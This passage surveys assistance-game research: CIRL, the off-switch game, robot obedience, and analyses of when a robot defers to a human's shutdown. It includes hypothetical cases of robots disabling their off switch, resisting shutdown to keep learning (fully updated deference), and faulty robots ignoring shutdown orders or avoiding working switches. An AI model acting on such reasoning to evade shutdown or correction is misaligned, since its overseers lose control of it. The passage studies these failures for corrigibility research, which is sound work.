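The experiment used a simulated human who steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 bell-shaped features. One version of the human simply maximized reward. The other chose the path τ that maximized

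φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) holds the path's feature totals, φ_θ holds the totals that the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up in order to teach. On one map with two good areas, the reward-maximizing human went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned little about the other. The teaching human visited both.

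Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, and with either number of features, the robot lost less reward and estimated θ more accurately after the teaching demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately noisy, since a robot learns less from behaviour it models as either random or perfect.

The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which real teachers don't know. But the participants in Ho and colleagues' study also took detours to make their goals clear, so the behaviour is realistic. The robot in these tests ran maximum entropy IRL and acted on a point estimate, so the experiment supports the claim about teaching but doesn't test the use of a full posterior.

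*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies another limit on a robot that uses plain IRL. If an action is optimal under two goals, the robot may be unable to tell from it which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes. In the two-room world, someone with rewards (1, 0) always goes to A, and someone with rewards (1, 1) goes there half the time. If the two are equally likely at first, one trip to A raises the probability of (1, 0) only to 2/3. The paper analyses when a human who chooses actions to communicate, and a robot that interprets them as communication, can reach an optimal solution of the full game.

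### What came from inverse reinforcement learning

The CIRL paper's citations and comparisons show where its parts came from.

| Part of CIRL | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Inferring a reward from behaviour | Russell's 1998 proposal, Ng and Russell |
| A prior over rewards, and planning for the posterior mean once learning ends | Ramachandran and Amir |
| Matching feature totals, used to compute teaching demonstrations | Abbeel and Ng |
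| The robot's inference in the experiment | Ziebart and colleagues |
| A robot that helps someone whose goal is hidden | Fern and colleagues |
| Reduction to a POMDP with a coordinator | Nayyar and colleagues |
| A human who takes the robot's learning into account | New in this combination |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier IRL algorithms as ways for the robot to track a hidden part of the state, assuming the human follows a particular fixed policy. On this view, Bayesian IRL is the special case where the human is a noisy expert who ignores the robot. They say the key difference between their work and that of Fern and colleagues is that Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment.

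### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

In their model, a robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

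- act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch, which yields U,
- switch itself off, which yields 0, or
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

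E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human, so waiting is never worse. Compared with acting at once, the robot gains the expected harm that the human prevents. Compared with switching itself off, it gains the expected benefit that the human lets through. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of these gains:

Δ = min{ E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0) }

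This is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure which.

For example, suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for the human yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the human blocks the action in the bad case, so the robot gains 6 more by leaving the switch alone than by acting at once.

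The inequality is an instance of the rule that free information never has negative value. The theorem about planning for the mean reward gives the robot no incentive to defer because it assumes that the robot can learn nothing more about the reward. That assumption fails when a person can switch the robot off, because the person's decision gives the robot information about the reward.

### People who press the wrong button

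If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

which is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. At e = 0.5 the human's decision carries no information, and waiting is worth 0.5, half as much as acting. The robot then has no more reason to keep its switch working than to stand in the open so that lightning can strike it.

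Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with the Boltzmann rule, under which the human allows an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (They write the formula with 1/β in place of β.) With β = 0.1, the human allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 4.4. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

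Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so the first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decision responds strongly to U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone, and the second term is what the robot would lose if such interventions were random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and that human mistakes follow a Boltzmann model. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

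Robots should sometimes defer less. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and does worse by waiting if the human might make a mistake.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations with noisy information about customers' preferences, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more possible actions.

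The paper assumes that the robot has a suitable posterior over U, which can come from any source, and derives the consequences. It cites CIRL but no earlier work on IRL, and it compares its main theorem to the value of information.

### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the link to Bayesian IRL explicit in the same group's next paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They point out that the off-switch game treats the robot's uncertainty in the abstract, whereas a real robot would have to learn preferences from what people do. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann rule, and the choices at one step don't affect the next.

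Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot performs Bayesian IRL on a person's orders and takes the best action under the posterior mean reward. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational, because every reward left in its posterior then makes the latest order optimal.

The two-room world shows how disobedience arises. Suppose someone orders a robot to room A nine times and then to room B. With the same three candidate rewards and β = 2/9 as before, the posterior gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.975 and (1, 1) nearly all of the rest. Room A is at least as good as room B under both rewards, so the robot treats the tenth order as a slip and goes to A. If the model is right, this is what the person would want. But if the person gave the tenth order because room A is on fire, and the robot's model has no feature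 for fire, the robot will still go to A.

As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only optimal orders. It gains most in the long run with people who make many mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them.

A simpler robot, which uses the single most likely reward and no prior, is more obedient at the start than the Bayesian robot. It follows the first order if any reward in its model would make that order the best choice, as long as the model allows large enough rewards. It also takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. The Bayesian robot has neither property, because a strong prior can outweigh an order, so a full posterior does not guarantee obedience, even early on.

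### Russell's three principles

Russell turned these ideas into a general proposal in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Bajgar and colleagues summarize its three principles in their 2026 paper on QVIRL:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

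CIRL satisfies all three, with a shared reward, a prior over θ and a human whose actions reveal θ. "Behaviour" can be defined broadly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat even writing a reward function as behaviour to interpret.

Bajgar and colleagues present apprenticeship learning through Bayesian IRL as a way to put the principles into practice. The prior over rewards expresses the initial uncertainty, and a person's demonstrations update it.

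This reading fits the principles, but it isn't enough to make a robot defer. A robot that has finished learning has no reason to wait for anyone. To defer, it has to expect to keep learning from people's reactions while it acts. QVIRL's active-learning tests come closer, since the program requests further demonstrations, but the simulated demonstrator still behaves as if alone.

### When the robot has learned enough

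The incentive to wait shrinks as the posterior sharpens. The table varies the probability that the action in the worked case is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

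At 0.99, the robot acts without asking if the delay would reduce the reward by more than 0.2 or if the human errs one time in thirty. If the 0.99 is correct, this does little harm, because there is little for the human to prevent.

A stronger objection is that a robot may prefer to resist now and learn later. Its proponents call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a powerful AI considers three theories equally probable: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. Blue is evidently wrong, but the AI can't tell which of the other two theories is right. It could let the programmer switch it off, because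 people left to themselves will probably get more of what they want than a guess would give them. But it can do better still by resisting, finding out which theory is true, and then acting on it.

The worked case shows the same incentive. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.7 to the robot. A robot that can disable its switch and learn from the person's old messages whether the action is good before deciding expects 7. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation. Its theorem assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how the robot can get information as well as on calibration.

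If one of the three theories is true, resisting would end with people getting what they want. But all three may be false, and then learning more would only make the AI more confident in the best false theory. The argument therefore does not refute the off-switch inequality. It shows that uncertainty cannot make up for a prior that leaves out what people actually want. An off switch is most valuable when designers are unsure whether their prior includes it.

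Russell and Yudkowsky both replied to Astral Codex Ten. Russell objected that the argument underrates how much progress it is to have a machine search for human values instead of writing them down. His analogy was that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write a correct algorithm for it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows a correct rule, and that an AI with an incorrect one would still extract what information it could from people and then pursue the wrong goal. Russell also maintained that a Bayesian AI that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. This answers the concern that an AI might become confident too early, but it doesn't help if the prior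 excludes the truth.

### A wrong prior or a wrong model

Overconfidence alone can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose the action in the worked case has a 0.7 chance of being good, but the robot's posterior puts the chance at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts, because at 0.99 it would defer only if the human erred less than 2% of the time. Acting is worth 1 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.35.

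*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which no order from the human helps. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot performs Bayesian IRL, but one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

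A faulty robot judges the risky action to be better for both values of θ. Orders can change only its belief about θ, so it ignores them, including an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human orders.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the switch works, a faulty robot will avoid it. Giving robots a large reward for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too. Giving them exactly the reward they expect to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch reduces their reward, but fails if avoiding it brings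 even a slight benefit.

The theorems from the off-switch game and Milli and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. A robot with some doubt about its own code might behave better, but Carey argues that nobody can build one that has doubts about everything that could matter. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers can verify, so that shutdown still works if the prior or the reward model is wrong.

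Milli and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in simulations with ten actions and ten reward features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards models with too many features.

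They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether a reward fitted to that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. With the right features, it almost always should. If it often would not, no reward in the model can explain some of the orders, and the robot should keep obeying. The test detects missing features only when they leave orders unexplained. In the two-room example, a reward that favours B explains the tenth order, so the test would not reveal that the robot's model has no feature for fire.

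### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. An AI assistant has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

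| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell from the request which kind of code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even when the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

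The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person better information can reduce oversight. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about every piece of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

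If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can again always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding a more limited channel can reduce deference, because even one additional message can make a new, less deferential plan the best one.

In all these examples, the assistant bypasses the person for the person's benefit, so the model doesn't show an AI turning against anyone. In practice, though, someone who sees an assistant act without asking can't easily tell whether it has useful private information or is wrong about what they want.

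### Does the robot want to know?

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the off-switch inequality also holds only if the robot maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and receives the human's answer without distortion.

An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free information because it might be misleading. In the worked case with a human who errs 5% of the time, suppose the robot maximizes its average result over the worst tenth of cases. Waiting is worth 6.35 on average, but there is a 1.5% chance that the human approves a bad action, which makes the average over the worst tenth −3. Switching off always yields 0, so the robot switches itself off without asking. If it had asked and the human had approved, it would have gone ahead, because the average over the worst tenth would then have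 been about 3.4.

This robot does no harm, but it doesn't defer, and it follows the kind of risk-averse planning rule that kept robots out of the lava. One reply is that designers should avoid such rules. Neth calls this reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people are averse to risk and may want machines that act on their behalf to be so too.

The requirement that the robot update by Bayes' rule is hard to meet because exact updating is intractable in large problems, as the history of algorithms for the IRL posterior suggests. Real robots will approximate it, and a robot that knows this may assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth has shown elsewhere that such an agent can rationally refuse free information in some situations. The guarantee therefore fails, although the result doesn't show that refusals would be common.

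Distorted answers are a more everyday problem. Neth borrows an example from Russell's book in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. If Alice always answers correctly but Rob mishears a fraction e of her answers, asking in this second case is worth 40.5 − 41e. Rob therefore books the room without asking if it expects to mishear more than about one answer in eighty.
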